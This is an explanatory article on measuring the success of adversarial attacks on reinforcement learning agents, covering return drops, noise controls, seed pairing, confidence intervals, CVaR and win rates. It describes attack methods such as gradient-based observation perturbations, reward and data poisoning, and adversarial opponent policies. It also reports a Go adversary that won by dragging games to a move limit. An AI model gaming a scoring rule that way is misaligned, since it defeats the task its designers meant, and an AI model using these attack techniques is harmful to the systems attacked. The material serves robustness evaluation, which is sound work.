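# Judging whether an adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent succeeded: reward loss, distribution tests and reward ratios

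## What an attacked agent is and what counts as success

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with the agent's observations, actions, opponents or training, usually to lower the reward it collects. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of the field's first two years, dates the first reports of these attacks to early 2017. Researchers have since attacked agents that play video games, drive simulated cars and control simulated robots.

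Papers in this field routinely report that an attack succeeded, but they use the word for several different findings, so an attack can succeed in one sense and fail in another.

### One game of Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down the edge of the screen to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The *state* consists of the actual positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's motion. The agent receives an *observation* of that state, usually the last four screen images, and picks an *action* (up, down or stay). It then receives a *reward* of +1 if the opponent missed the ball, −1 if the agent missed it and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions.

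An *episode* is one complete game, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. An agent that wins 21–5 has a return of 16, and one that loses 3–21 has a return of −18. During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won now. Researchers testing a trained agent generally report the undiscounted sum.

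The same agent scores differently from game to game. Behzadan and Munir point out that many agents still choose their actions partly at random after training. The policy gives probabilities, say 0.7 for up and 0.3 for down, and the program draws the action from them. The game can add randomness too, for instance through the random number of idle frames that testers often insert at the start. Small differences grow because every action changes the situations the agent meets next. For example, if an agent gets returns of 20, 14, 18, 21 and 11 in five unattacked games (invented figures, with a mean of 16.8) and 12 in a sixth game under attack, the attack may have had no effect.

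The agent under attack is the *victim*. Its *natural return* is the reward it collects without the attacker, and its *attacked return* is the reward it collects with the attacker present.

### Where an attacker can act

Most published attacks alter the victim's observations, according to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from October 2025. The attacker sits between the game and the victim and changes each image slightly before the network receives it. The ball stays where it was; only the picture of it is wrong. A *perturbation budget*, written ε, limits how far the attacker may change the observation at each step. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, include in their open-source library for testing agents:

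o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL)

Here o is the true observation, o′ is the altered one, and L is a loss that grows as the policy's output gets worse. For each input value, the attacker finds which direction of change raises the loss and moves the value by ε in that direction.

An attacker can also leave the observations alone and alter the action after the victim chooses it. Wu and colleagues describe one attack that picks the change giving the lowest immediate reward at every step, and another that looks several steps ahead and uses most of its budget on the steps that matter. In robotics, small deviations in each movement can add up to a failure.

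Sometimes the attacker is another player. Behzadan and Munir trained a second vehicle that was rewarded for causing collisions, and it learned to exploit the way the victim's car avoided obstacles. It did not tamper with the victim's sensors or controls.

Attacks on training data corrupt the observations, rewards or stored experience while the agent is still learning from them. Behzadan and Munir summarise work by Han and colleagues, who flipped the sign of the reward in at most 5% of the experiences at each training step. The agent learned more slowly but still found the optimal actions given enough time. Because the victim's policy is not fixed during a training attack, the tester has to compare an agent trained with the attacker to one trained without. Wu and colleagues also count tampering with the network's weights as an attack.

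### Why counting wrong actions is not enough

Much of this work uses methods from attacks on image classifiers, where success is easy to define because every test picture has a correct label. If the attacker makes the classifier mislabel 900 pictures out of 1,000, the attack has a 90% success rate. A mistake on one picture has no effect on the next.

An agent's individual steps have no such labels. In chess, as Behzadan and Munir observe, a player may receive no reward for any move until the game is over. A tester can still count the steps at which the attack changed the victim's action, but that count is only loosely related to reward. In Pong, moving up instead of down while the ball is travelling towards the opponent doesn't affect the score as long as the paddle gets back in time. The same error loses the point when the ball is one step from the paddle, and a similarly timed error in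 driving may end the episode.

The number of steps an attack perturbs is a poor guide to how much reward the victim loses. Lin and colleagues built an attack that acts only when the victim's network shows a large gap between its best and worst actions, meaning that the choice matters. Perturbing 25% of the observations in this way did as much damage as perturbing all of them. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack by Sun and colleagues succeeded with a single step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in Pong and in Breakout, but it does not give the size of the loss that counted as success. Conversely, Wu and colleagues cite a criticism by Chan and colleagues that pushing a victim towards a worse action at every step may do little to its cumulative reward.

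A tester also cannot count successes step by step. The effect of a perturbation may take several steps to appear, so the tester cannot match each perturbation to the reward that follows it. If the policy is stochastic, an odd action may be due to chance rather than the attack. The episode is therefore the natural unit for measuring a loss of reward.

### Four questions in one word

A claim that an attack succeeded may be about whether the attacker changed anything, how much reward the victim lost, what resources the attack used, or whether the attacker got the intended outcome.

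An agent's returns vary even without an attacker, so the tester needs many natural and many attacked episodes, and a way to decide whether the two sets of returns differ by more than chance would explain. One option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. A statistically significant difference is weak evidence of success on its own, because with enough episodes even a half-point drop in Pong will be significant, though no one would call the agent beaten.

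The usual measure of the loss is the *return drop*, the mean natural return minus the mean attacked return. If the agent with the mean of 16.8 averages 4.8 under attack, the drop is 12 points. That is large in Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21, but tiny in a game with scores in the tens of thousands, so some researchers divide one mean by the other and report a reward ratio.

An attack's requirements include the perturbation budget, the number of steps the attacker must perturb, how much the attacker must know about the victim's network, and the effort of training the attacker. Lin and colleagues' timed attack reduces reward as much as attacking every frame, but with far fewer perturbations. They also argued that constant interference would be easier to detect.

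An agent's reward may not show whether it achieved the intended outcome. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack on a team of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the attacker altered one team member's observations. The team's reward fell by 53%, from 20 to 9.4, but its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. Other attackers try to steer the victim into a chosen state or behaviour rather than reduce its reward.

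Ilahi and colleagues give a 70% success rate for two separate attacks, but the fuller account by Behzadan and Munir shows that the two figures measure unrelated things. In one experiment, more than 70% of the perturbations made for one network also worked on a second network trained on the same game. In the other, the attacker lured the victim into a chosen state within 40 steps about 70% of the time in three of the five games tested. Neither figure measures how much reward the victim lost.

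### A field without a common measure

Behzadan and Munir wrote in 2018 that the metrics in use were "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". They noted that groups working on the same problem lacked consistent metrics, which made their results hard to compare. The measures that they and later authors list mostly assess different things.

| Measure | Listed by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
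| Mean return over episodes | Behzadan and Munir | Reward lost |
| Smallest ε at which the attack succeeds | Behzadan and Munir | Cost |
| Steps or episodes needed to reach the attacker's goal | Behzadan and Munir | Cost |
| Share of perturbations that carry over to another network | Behzadan and Munir | Whether anything changed |
| Performance gap between normal and attacked agent | Ilahi and colleagues | Reward lost |
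| Share of steps on which the victim takes the attacker's chosen action | Ilahi and colleagues | Intended outcome |
| Consecutive perturbed steps before complete failure | Ilahi and colleagues | Cost |

Several of the measures of attack effort are circular. Finding the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds requires first deciding what counts as success. Ogunmolu and colleagues proposed gradually lowering the penalty an adversary incurs for acting and recording the point at which the damage becomes unacceptable. Behzadan and Munir presented this proposal as new and not yet in use. It is circular too, because someone has to choose what level of damage is unacceptable.

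The terminology is also inconsistent. In the scheme by Behzadan and Hsu that Ilahi and colleagues reproduce, "adversarial regret" means the drop in return. "Test-time robustness" is the largest regret an attacker can cause, so a higher robustness score means a more fragile agent. "Resilience" is first defined as the smallest number of perturbations that does the most damage, but the procedure for measuring it produces an average return. Ilahi and colleagues concluded that the existing measures covered only part of the problem and that the field needed standard benchmarks.

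Five years later, Wu and colleagues found a unified standard "still lacking". They wrote that most studies test particular attacks on particular tasks and concentrate on performance, with too little attention to safety constraints, the computation required and the demands of real-time use. They cite only the survey by Ilahi and colleagues for the missing standard, so they are repeating an older judgement rather than reporting a new count. Their statement is still some evidence, because they had just reviewed several more years of attacks and defences and named no unified standard that had emerged since.

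Mohan and colleagues also complained in June 2026 that studies differ in attack settings, perturbation budgets, metrics and reporting. They have an interest in making this criticism because they offer their own library as the remedy. The library computes mean and median return, the average of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), rates of early termination, and the area under the curve of performance against ε, but users must choose among them.

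Two papers from September 2026 test agents against the same three learned attackers, Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD, but summarise the results differently. Each attacker has to train its own network before it can attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) argues for running many attacker configurations, 432 for PA-AD, and reporting the lowest return or the CVaR across them. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises earlier work for trying too few attackers (30, 50 or 216), but reports the interquartile mean of the episode returns, which is the average of the middle half, with their standard deviation and the worst result among the three kinds of attack. Because the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of episodes, a victim that collapsed in one episode out of five would keep a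 good score, and only the standard deviation would reflect the collapses.

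## Setting up the comparison between attacked and unattacked runs

An interquartile mean, a worst case and a plain return drop are all computed from a set of natural returns and a set of attacked returns. If the two sets of runs differ in anything besides the attacker, no summary statistic can correct for it afterwards. The tester therefore first fixes the victim and chooses the score to record, then runs the victim unattacked, then under random noise as large as the attack, and finally under the attack itself. The published figures come from new episodes that were not used to tune the attacker.

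### The victim, the score and the natural run

Fixing the victim means keeping the network's weights, action-selection rule, game version and image processing the same in every condition. The action-selection rule is easy to overlook. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the training curves show policies that sample their actions at random, while the results table shows final policies that always take their preferred action. A tester who compared the natural return from the curves with the attacked return from the table would attribute the effect of changing the rule to the attack. The victim must also stop learning during the test, because otherwise the drop in reward reflects both the attack's damage and the effects of learning.

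Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the training data instead, altering 1% of a recorded dataset. To test this kind of attack, the tester has to train agents on both the clean and the altered data, using several seeds and keeping the learning algorithm, its settings and the amount of training the same. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines all the program's random draws, including the network's initial weights.

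The tester should choose the score before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever of return, win rate and episode length fell furthest. The logged reward may also differ from the game's own reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes training set-ups that multiply every reward by a constant, often 0.1, to help the network learn. If only the attacked runs log the rescaled reward, a constant of 0.1 will produce an apparent tenfold loss even if the attack has no effect.

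Testers who don't run the unattacked agent themselves have to take its return from someone else's paper, and unattacked returns do not carry over well between codebases. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one learning algorithm, TRPO, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with the same network size. The mean returns were 1,939, 834 and 205.

Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student network to copy a teacher's play and then attacked the student. They took the results for two comparison agents from an earlier paper. A third comparison agent faced an attack that refined each perturbation in 4 steps, while the student faced attacks with 10 and 50 steps. Each agent's drop in reward is still informative, but the ranking of the agents partly reflects differences in the tests.

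### Noise of the same size

Some agents fail under any disturbance, so a drop in return alone does not show that the attacker's calculations did the damage. A run with random noise of the same size as the attack shows how much of the drop would happen without those calculations. Suppose the Pong agent averages 16.8 unattacked, 13.8 under noise and 4.8 under attack (invented figures). Noise accounts for 3 of the 12 points lost, and the other 9 come from the attacker's choice of which way to push each pixel. If the noise run had averaged 5.5, the attacker's choices would have added only 0.7 points to the loss.

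The random noise has to match the attack's perturbations closely in size. The fast gradient sign method moves nearly every input value by the full ε, so the matching noise moves each value up or down by ε at random. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε is a weaker control because its average change is only half as large. Likewise, if the attacker perturbs a quarter of the steps, the noise run has to perturb a quarter of the steps, picked at random.

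*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) found that simple image changes can lower an agent's score more than an optimised attack does, which is a good reason to include them in the comparison. The attack computed each perturbation from the victim's network. The study also tested six image changes that ignore the network: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, a change of perspective, and compression artefacts. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the agent scored 15 points under the attack and 1 after the change of perspective. In James Bond, it scored 285 under the attack and 45 after the brightness change. The attack was sometimes more damaging. In River Raid, the agent scored 1,168 under the attack and 2,589 under compression artefacts.

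These image changes are not strictly noise controls, because Korkmaz set their strength separately for each game and measured their size with a model of human visual similarity instead of ε. Even so, a tester who had run only the optimised attack could easily have concluded that it had found a special weakness, when tilting the picture slightly would have done as much damage.

To test their claim that their method finds the most damaging data to alter, Zhou and colleagues made changes of at most 5% to sequences picked at random, by two earlier methods and by their own method. They reported the most damage from their own. Other studies omit the random control. In *A Unified and Constrained View*, one HalfCheetah agent falls from a return of 5,666 to −89 under the worst attack, but the results table has no column for random noise. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the attacker found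 a subtle weakness or the agent cannot cope with sensor error at all.

### Fresh episodes for the final figures

A tester normally tries several attacker settings and keeps the one that hurts the victim most, but part of that setting's apparent strength is luck. Suppose 40 equally strong attackers are each tested over 50 episodes in a game where returns have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each measured mean will typically be off by about 0.7 points, and the lowest of the 40 will be about 1.5 points below the true mean on average, so publishing it would overstate the return drop by that much. Running the chosen attacker again on new episodes removes this bias, so the tester should reserve separate seeds for tuning and reporting.

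Selection can also favour the victim. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers discarded agents that did badly against 40 preliminary attackers, ran the full range of attackers on the rest, and reported the agent that held up best. Choosing the strongest-looking attacker lowers the reported return, while choosing the sturdiest-looking agent raises it, and the published figures do not show which effect is larger. The paper describes no final run on fresh episodes, although with 1,000 episodes per attack, luck in individual games matters little.

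Researchers can make the same mistake with seeds. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much Atari agents vary, warns that researchers who select seeds may be making many comparisons without correcting for them. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports that several known codebases contain code that searches for the best seed.

### Pairing runs by seed

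The tester can reduce noise by starting each natural episode and its attacked counterpart from the same seed. Both games then begin with the same number of idle frames and the same sequence of random draws, and the tester calculates the difference in return within each pair. Here are the five natural returns from the earlier Pong example, with invented results for a mild attack.

| Seed | Natural return | Attacked return | Drop |
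|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Mean | 16.8 | 14.4 | 2.4 |

If the tester treats the two columns as unrelated groups, the drop of 2.4 has a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of 2.8 and could easily be due to chance. The drops within pairs range only from 2 to 3, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.24. Seed 5 was a hard game for both versions of the agent, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels out that difficulty.

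In general, the variance of the difference between a natural and an attacked return is

σ_N² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Nσ_A

where σ_N and σ_A are the standard deviations of the two kinds of return and ρ is the correlation between paired returns. With both standard deviations at 5 and ρ at 0.6, the variance falls from 50 to 20, and 50 pairs give as much precision as 125 unpaired episodes in each condition. At ρ = 0 pairing gains nothing.

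Real pairs are rarely as tidy as the five above. Once the attack changes a single action, the ball and paddles are in different places, and every later random draw affects a different situation. After a few rallies, the two games may share little except their start. Strong attacks make the games diverge early, so pairing helps least when the damage is large, which is also when the tester needs it least. The mean difference remains a fair estimate whatever the correlation, as long as the tester analyses it with a test for paired data.

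Separate random-number generators for the game, the victim and the attacker keep paired runs aligned for longer. If all three share one generator, the attacker's first random draw shifts every draw after it, and the games diverge even if the attack has not changed any action.

Setting a seed does not guarantee that a program repeats itself exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes sample code that seeds Python and two numerical libraries separately, and warns that the strictest setting can slow training and may not cover every operation. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the sources of this variation one at a time. A simple check is to run the unattacked victim twice from the same seed. If the returns differ, the hardware or software is introducing randomness that the seed does not control, and pairing runs by seed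 will remove less noise than expected.

### Episodes, attackers and victims

How far a result generalises depends on what the tester independently repeated, called the unit of replication. The tester can repeat the episodes, the attacker's training or the victim's training.

| What the tester repeats | What changes each time | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Starting conditions and random draws | This attacker lowers this victim's return |
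| Trained attackers | The attacker's network, trained from a new seed | This attack method reliably harms this victim |
| Trained victims | The victim's network, trained from a new seed | Agents trained this way are vulnerable, or robust, to the attack |

The fast gradient sign method has no attacker network to train, so the middle row does not apply to it.

Suppose a tester trains 5 victims with one method and plays 50 attacked episodes with each. That gives 250 returns, but the 50 from any one victim come from the same network with the same weaknesses. For a claim about the training method there are only 5 independent units. The standard error of the overall mean shows why:

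√(σ_v²/V + σ_e²/(V × E))

Here V is the number of victims, E is the number of episodes per victim, σ_v is the standard deviation of the victims' true means and σ_e is the standard deviation of one victim's returns from episode to episode. If σ_v is 6 and σ_e is 5 (again invented), the standard error is 2.7. Treating all 250 returns as independent would give 0.5, which is far too small. Playing 500 episodes with each victim leaves the standard error at 2.7, while training 10 victims lowers it to 1.9. The simplest sound analysis is to compute one return drop per victim and treat the five drops as the data.

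### How much seeds matter

Henderson and colleagues tested how much agents differ when only the random seed changes. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A t-test, which checks whether two means differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.0016. A naive reader would conclude that one group used a better algorithm, although both used the same one.

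The experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often, because Henderson and colleagues report only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Their confidence intervals are more useful for planning, because they show how much the uncertainty in mean return depends on the algorithm and the task. On HalfCheetah, the DDPG algorithm had a mean return of 5,037 with a 95% interval from 3,664 to 6,574, or about 29% either side of the mean. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, TRPO had a mean of 2,965 with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076, or about 4% either side.

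Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number of runs, but they suggested a power analysis, which estimates how many seeds are needed to detect a difference of a given size. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) took up that suggestion. It also points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers average only their best runs. The advice has changed little since, and in August 2026 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warned that "a single lucky seed is not evidence".

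All of this work studied agents without an attacker, so it does not establish how much attacked returns vary from seed to seed. It does apply directly to learned attackers, because many of them are reinforcement learning agents themselves. *A Unified and Constrained View* trains two of its three kinds of attacker with PPO, for which Henderson and colleagues found an interval of 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah. An attacker trained once from an unlucky seed could make a fragile victim look robust.

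### Sample sizes in four attack studies

The number of episodes averaged for each reported mean varies a hundredfold across published studies. The last column below gives the standard error of the drop in mean return, as a fraction of the standard deviation of a single episode's return. It assumes independent episodes, with the same number of episodes and the same standard deviation in attacked and unattacked runs.

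| Study | Behind each reported mean | Spread reported | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues (2020) | 50 episodes | Yes | 0.20 |
| Korkmaz (2023) | 10 "independent runs" | Standard error | 0.45 |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | 50 trajectories (episodes) | None | 0.20 |
| *A Unified and Constrained View* (2026) | 1,000 episodes (20 seeds of 50) | Standard deviation | 0.045 |

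In a game with a standard deviation of 5 points, those fractions come to 2.2 points for 10 episodes, 1 point for 50 and 0.2 points for 1,000.

Korkmaz does not specify what a "run" is, but each was probably a single game, judging by the reported scores. One Bank Heist result has a mean of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.948, which is what nine scores of 0 and one of 10 produce. Another, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard error of 1.264, fits eight scores of 0 and two of 10. Ten games are enough when an agent's score collapses to almost nothing, as it did there, but not to rank attacks whose effects are close. The figures also don't show whether the ten games came from one trained agent or several.

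With 50 episodes, an agent can average a higher score under attack than without one. The agent tested by Qu and colleagues averaged 29,252 in Road Runner without an attacker and between 30,084 and 32,396 under six different attacks. In Boxing it averaged 74.2 without an attacker and between 74.5 and 85.2 with one. The attacks may have helped slightly, but the natural scores may also have been low by chance. All six attacked means in each game were compared with the same natural mean, so one unlucky set of natural games would make every attack look harmless. The Road Runner gap for their main attack is about 1.9 standard errors if the published spreads are standard deviations over episodes. When several attacks share one natural run, the tester should give that run more episodes than any single attack. For six attacks and equal spread, the most efficient split gives the natural run about 2.4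 times as many episodes as each attack.

Zhou and colleagues report that an agent trained on clean data for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, averaged a reward of 3,132, and one trained on the poisoned data averaged 438. A gap that large would probably appear over any reasonable number of episodes. But the attack acts through training, so repeating the experiment means training a new agent, and 50 trajectories from one poisoned agent give little evidence of how another would perform. The results tables don't report the spread across trajectories or across trained agents.

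The 20 seeds in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* are evaluation seeds, which vary the episodes but not the victim's network. The researchers trained policies with three seeds and reported one selected agent per method. They applied the interquartile mean from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) to one agent's episodes, so it reduces the influence of unusual games but not of luck in training.

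Their figures therefore measure particular agents precisely. On Walker2D, an agent trained with their RaC-SA method kept a return of 3,866 under its worst attack, against 401 for an agent trained with the older method it builds on. Chance variation over 1,000 episodes cannot explain a gap of 3,465. The broader claim that the new method produces more robust agents is based on one chosen agent per method in each of three environments, and in Hopper the older method scored slightly higher, 1,129 to 1,074.

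Computing time explains much of this. Training the full set of attackers for one method in one environment took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and each victim needed newly trained attackers, so four more victims would have added roughly 5,500 hours per method and environment. Tuning the attackers on one victim and retraining with only the best few settings against the others would take less time, though settings tuned on one network may do less damage to another.

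## Measuring how much reward the agent lost

The simplest measure of the damage is the drop in return. The calculations below use an invented data set of ten natural and ten attacked episodes, run on separate seeds and sorted from lowest to highest return.

| Condition | Returns (invented) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 104, 106, 108 | 100.5 |
| Attacked | 40, 55, 88, 90, 93, 94, 96, 98, 102, 105 | 86.1 |

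The drop is 100.5 − 86.1 = 14.4 points. Another twenty episodes would give a different figure, so the tester also needs a *confidence interval*. This is a range that, if recalculated for each repeat of the experiment, would contain the true drop in a stated share of the repeats, usually 95%.

### Welch's interval

Welch's method allows the two sets of returns to have different spreads. That matters here because the standard deviation is 5.0 for the natural returns (s_N) and 21.3 for the attacked ones (s_A). With n_N natural and n_A attacked episodes, the standard error of the drop is

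SE = √(s_N²/n_N + s_A²/n_A) = √(2.47 + 45.23) = 6.9

The interval is the drop plus or minus t × SE. The multiplier t grows when the tester has few episodes from which to estimate the spread. It depends on a quantity called the degrees of freedom:

df = (s_N²/n_N + s_A²/n_A)² / [(s_N²/n_N)²/(n_N − 1) + (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1)]

Here df is about 10, so t = 2.23 and the 95% interval for the drop is 14.4 ± 15.4, or −1.0 to 29.8. The interval includes zero, so ten episodes of each kind are not enough to rule out that the attack had no effect on mean reward.

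Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the attacked episodes, which contribute 45.23 of the 47.70 under the square root. Adding attacked episodes therefore reduces the uncertainty more than adding natural ones. If the spreads stayed the same, splitting the 20 episodes into 16 attacked and 4 natural would give a standard error of 5.9. With 100 episodes of each kind and the same drop, the interval would narrow to 10.1 to 18.7.

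### The bootstrap interval

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the episodes the tester already has. It takes four steps:

1. Draw ten returns at random from the natural set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some returns appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the attacked set.
3. Subtract the second mean from the first and record the result.
4. Repeat thousands of times, sort the recorded drops, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

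In one draw, the natural returns might average 100.0 and the attacked returns, with 55 drawn twice, might average 81.4, a drop of 18.6. Over many draws, the middle 95% of the drops runs from about 3 to 28.

If each attacked episode shares a seed with a natural one, the tester resamples the reward differences between paired episodes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compared versions of a learning algorithm this way, with 50 paired training seeds and 50,000 resamples.

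The two methods often agree. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, with five seeds per algorithm, Welch's test gave p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval ran from 259 to 1,564, so both indicated a real difference. They disagree on the invented data, where Welch's interval includes zero and the bootstrap interval does not.

Published advice is divided too. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's test because it produced fewer false positives than the alternatives with similar power. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default because it makes few assumptions about the data, though it needs more data points to give a tight interval. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, measured how often bootstrap intervals missed the true value and concluded that most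 comparisons need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment before researchers can trust the intervals.

That study counted training seeds, but the weakness applies to episodes as well. A bootstrap can only reuse returns already observed. If the attack sometimes drives the return to zero but did not do so in any of the ten episodes, no resample will include a zero. Welch's interval is safer for ten episodes because it is wider, although two very low returns out of ten also make its assumption of roughly normal sample means doubtful. Running more episodes is better. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests about 100 runs per group when the gap is half a standard deviation, 20 when it is one and 5 to 10 when it is two. The gap here is 0.93 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from the average of the two variances.

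### What each summary reveals

Two of the ten attacked episodes account for 10.6 points of the 14.4-point mean drop. These two average 47.5, which is 53 below the natural mean, while the other eight average 95.75, which is 4.75 below it. The mean drop does not describe any of the attacked episodes.

| Summary | Natural | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100.5 | 86.1 | 14.4 |
| Median | 100.5 | 93.5 | 7.0 |
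| Mean of the middle six episodes | 100.7 | 93.2 | 7.5 |
| Mean of the worst two episodes | 93.5 | 47.5 | 46.0 |

The median is the midpoint of the sorted returns, so it would be the same if the two worst episodes had returned −1,000. The mean of the middle six returns, a version of the interquartile mean, also excludes those two episodes. By both measures, the attack takes about 7 points from a typical episode. A tester who reported only the median would make the attack look mild and miss the collapses.

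The ruined episodes lower the mean, but an attack that took exactly 14.4 points from every episode would lower it by the same amount. The worst two episodes would then average 79.1 instead of 47.5. The standard deviation distinguishes the two attacks, since it would stay at 5.0 under the steady one but rises to 21.3 under this one. The simplest safeguard is to publish every return, which takes one line per condition when there are ten episodes.

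### The worst episodes: conditional value at risk

The mean of the worst two episodes out of ten is an estimate of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure that researchers borrowed from finance. *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training agents to avoid bad outcomes, defines it in two steps. The value at risk, VaR_α, is the smallest return z such that at least a share α of episodes return z or less. CVaR is the average of those values over the whole tail:

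CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x dx

The tester sorts the returns and averages the lowest share α of them. At α = 0.2, the invented attacked set has a CVaR of (40 + 55)/2 = 47.5. If the share is not a whole number of episodes, the last one counts in part. At α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half episodes, and its mean is (40 + 55 + 0.5 × 88)/2.5 = 55.6. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean of all the returns.

Value at risk (VaR) alone is a weaker measure than CVaR because it gives only the return at the edge of the tail. At α = 0.2, VaR is 55 for the attacked set. If the worst episode had returned −500 instead of 40, VaR would still be 55, but CVaR would fall to −222.5.

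The same average is sometimes taken over attackers instead of episodes, which measures a different quantity. Papers also differ in which end of the distribution they treat as bad. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies CVaR to costs, where high values are bad, so it averages the 10 highest costs out of 100 episodes. A tester should state which end of the distribution is bad and what share of the distribution the average covers.

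The lower tail of the reward distribution matters more than the mean when good episodes can't make up for bad ones. For example, if a delivery robot falls down a staircase on one trip in ten, being slightly faster on the other nine doesn't make up for the falls. The mean is the better measure when rewards add up across episodes, as in a game where only the season's total counts.

*Safe on Average* calls a policy tail-safe when the CVaR of its cost stays within a fixed budget. A policy with an acceptable average cost can still exceed that budget. The paper also reports return alongside tail cost, because a policy can keep its costs low by not doing the task. Likewise, a tester who counts only collisions would miss an attack that makes a driving agent stop and stay still.

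The drawback of CVaR is that it uses only a fraction of the data. In the invented set it is the average of just two returns, 40 and 55, so the estimate is imprecise. About one bootstrap resample in nine contains neither of them, and the 95% interval for the attacked CVaR runs from 40 to about 90. To have ten episodes in the tail, the tester needs 50 episodes at α = 0.2 and 100 at α = 0.1.

### Games with a winner

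Many tasks end in a win or a loss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the mean return is the victim's win rate, and the return drop is the fall in that rate.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) trained adversaries to play against simulated robots. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. A normal blocker won 47% of 1,000 episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. The runner's win rate fell from 53% to 14%, a drop of 39 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 35 to 43.

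To find out how the adversary caused the loss, Gleave and colleagues repeated the game with a runner that could not see the adversary's position. This runner won 99% of the time, so the adversary had caused the loss through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

The normal opponent's win rate is the reference point, because an adversary can win most of its games and still fail as an attack if a normal opponent wins more. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, an adversary won 62% of its games against one victim, but a normal opponent won more. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won as often as 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout, where the kicker can miss on its own, but less than 1% of the time in sumo and the blocking game.

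The tester also has to decide how to score games that nobody wins. Gleave and colleagues reported ties separately and gave their adversaries a negative reward for them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), an adversary in training learned to prolong games of Go until they reached a move limit, at which point the program scored the unfinished board. The adversary could win that way from a position it would have lost by playing on. When the researchers counted such games as losses for the adversary, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero.

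#### An interval for a win rate

For k wins in n games, the observed win rate is p = k/n and the simplest 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that its adversary won 72% of 50 games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. That is 36 wins, so the interval is 72% ± 12 points, or 60% to 84%.

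The formula fails when one side wins every game. With 0 wins in 50, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, even though the adversary might win some games if more were played. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which both Go studies use, avoids this. For k wins, its lower end is the true win rate at which the chance of k or more wins is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of k or fewer wins is 2.5%. For 0 wins in 50, the upper end solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 7.1%. For 36 wins in 50, the interval is 58% to 84%.

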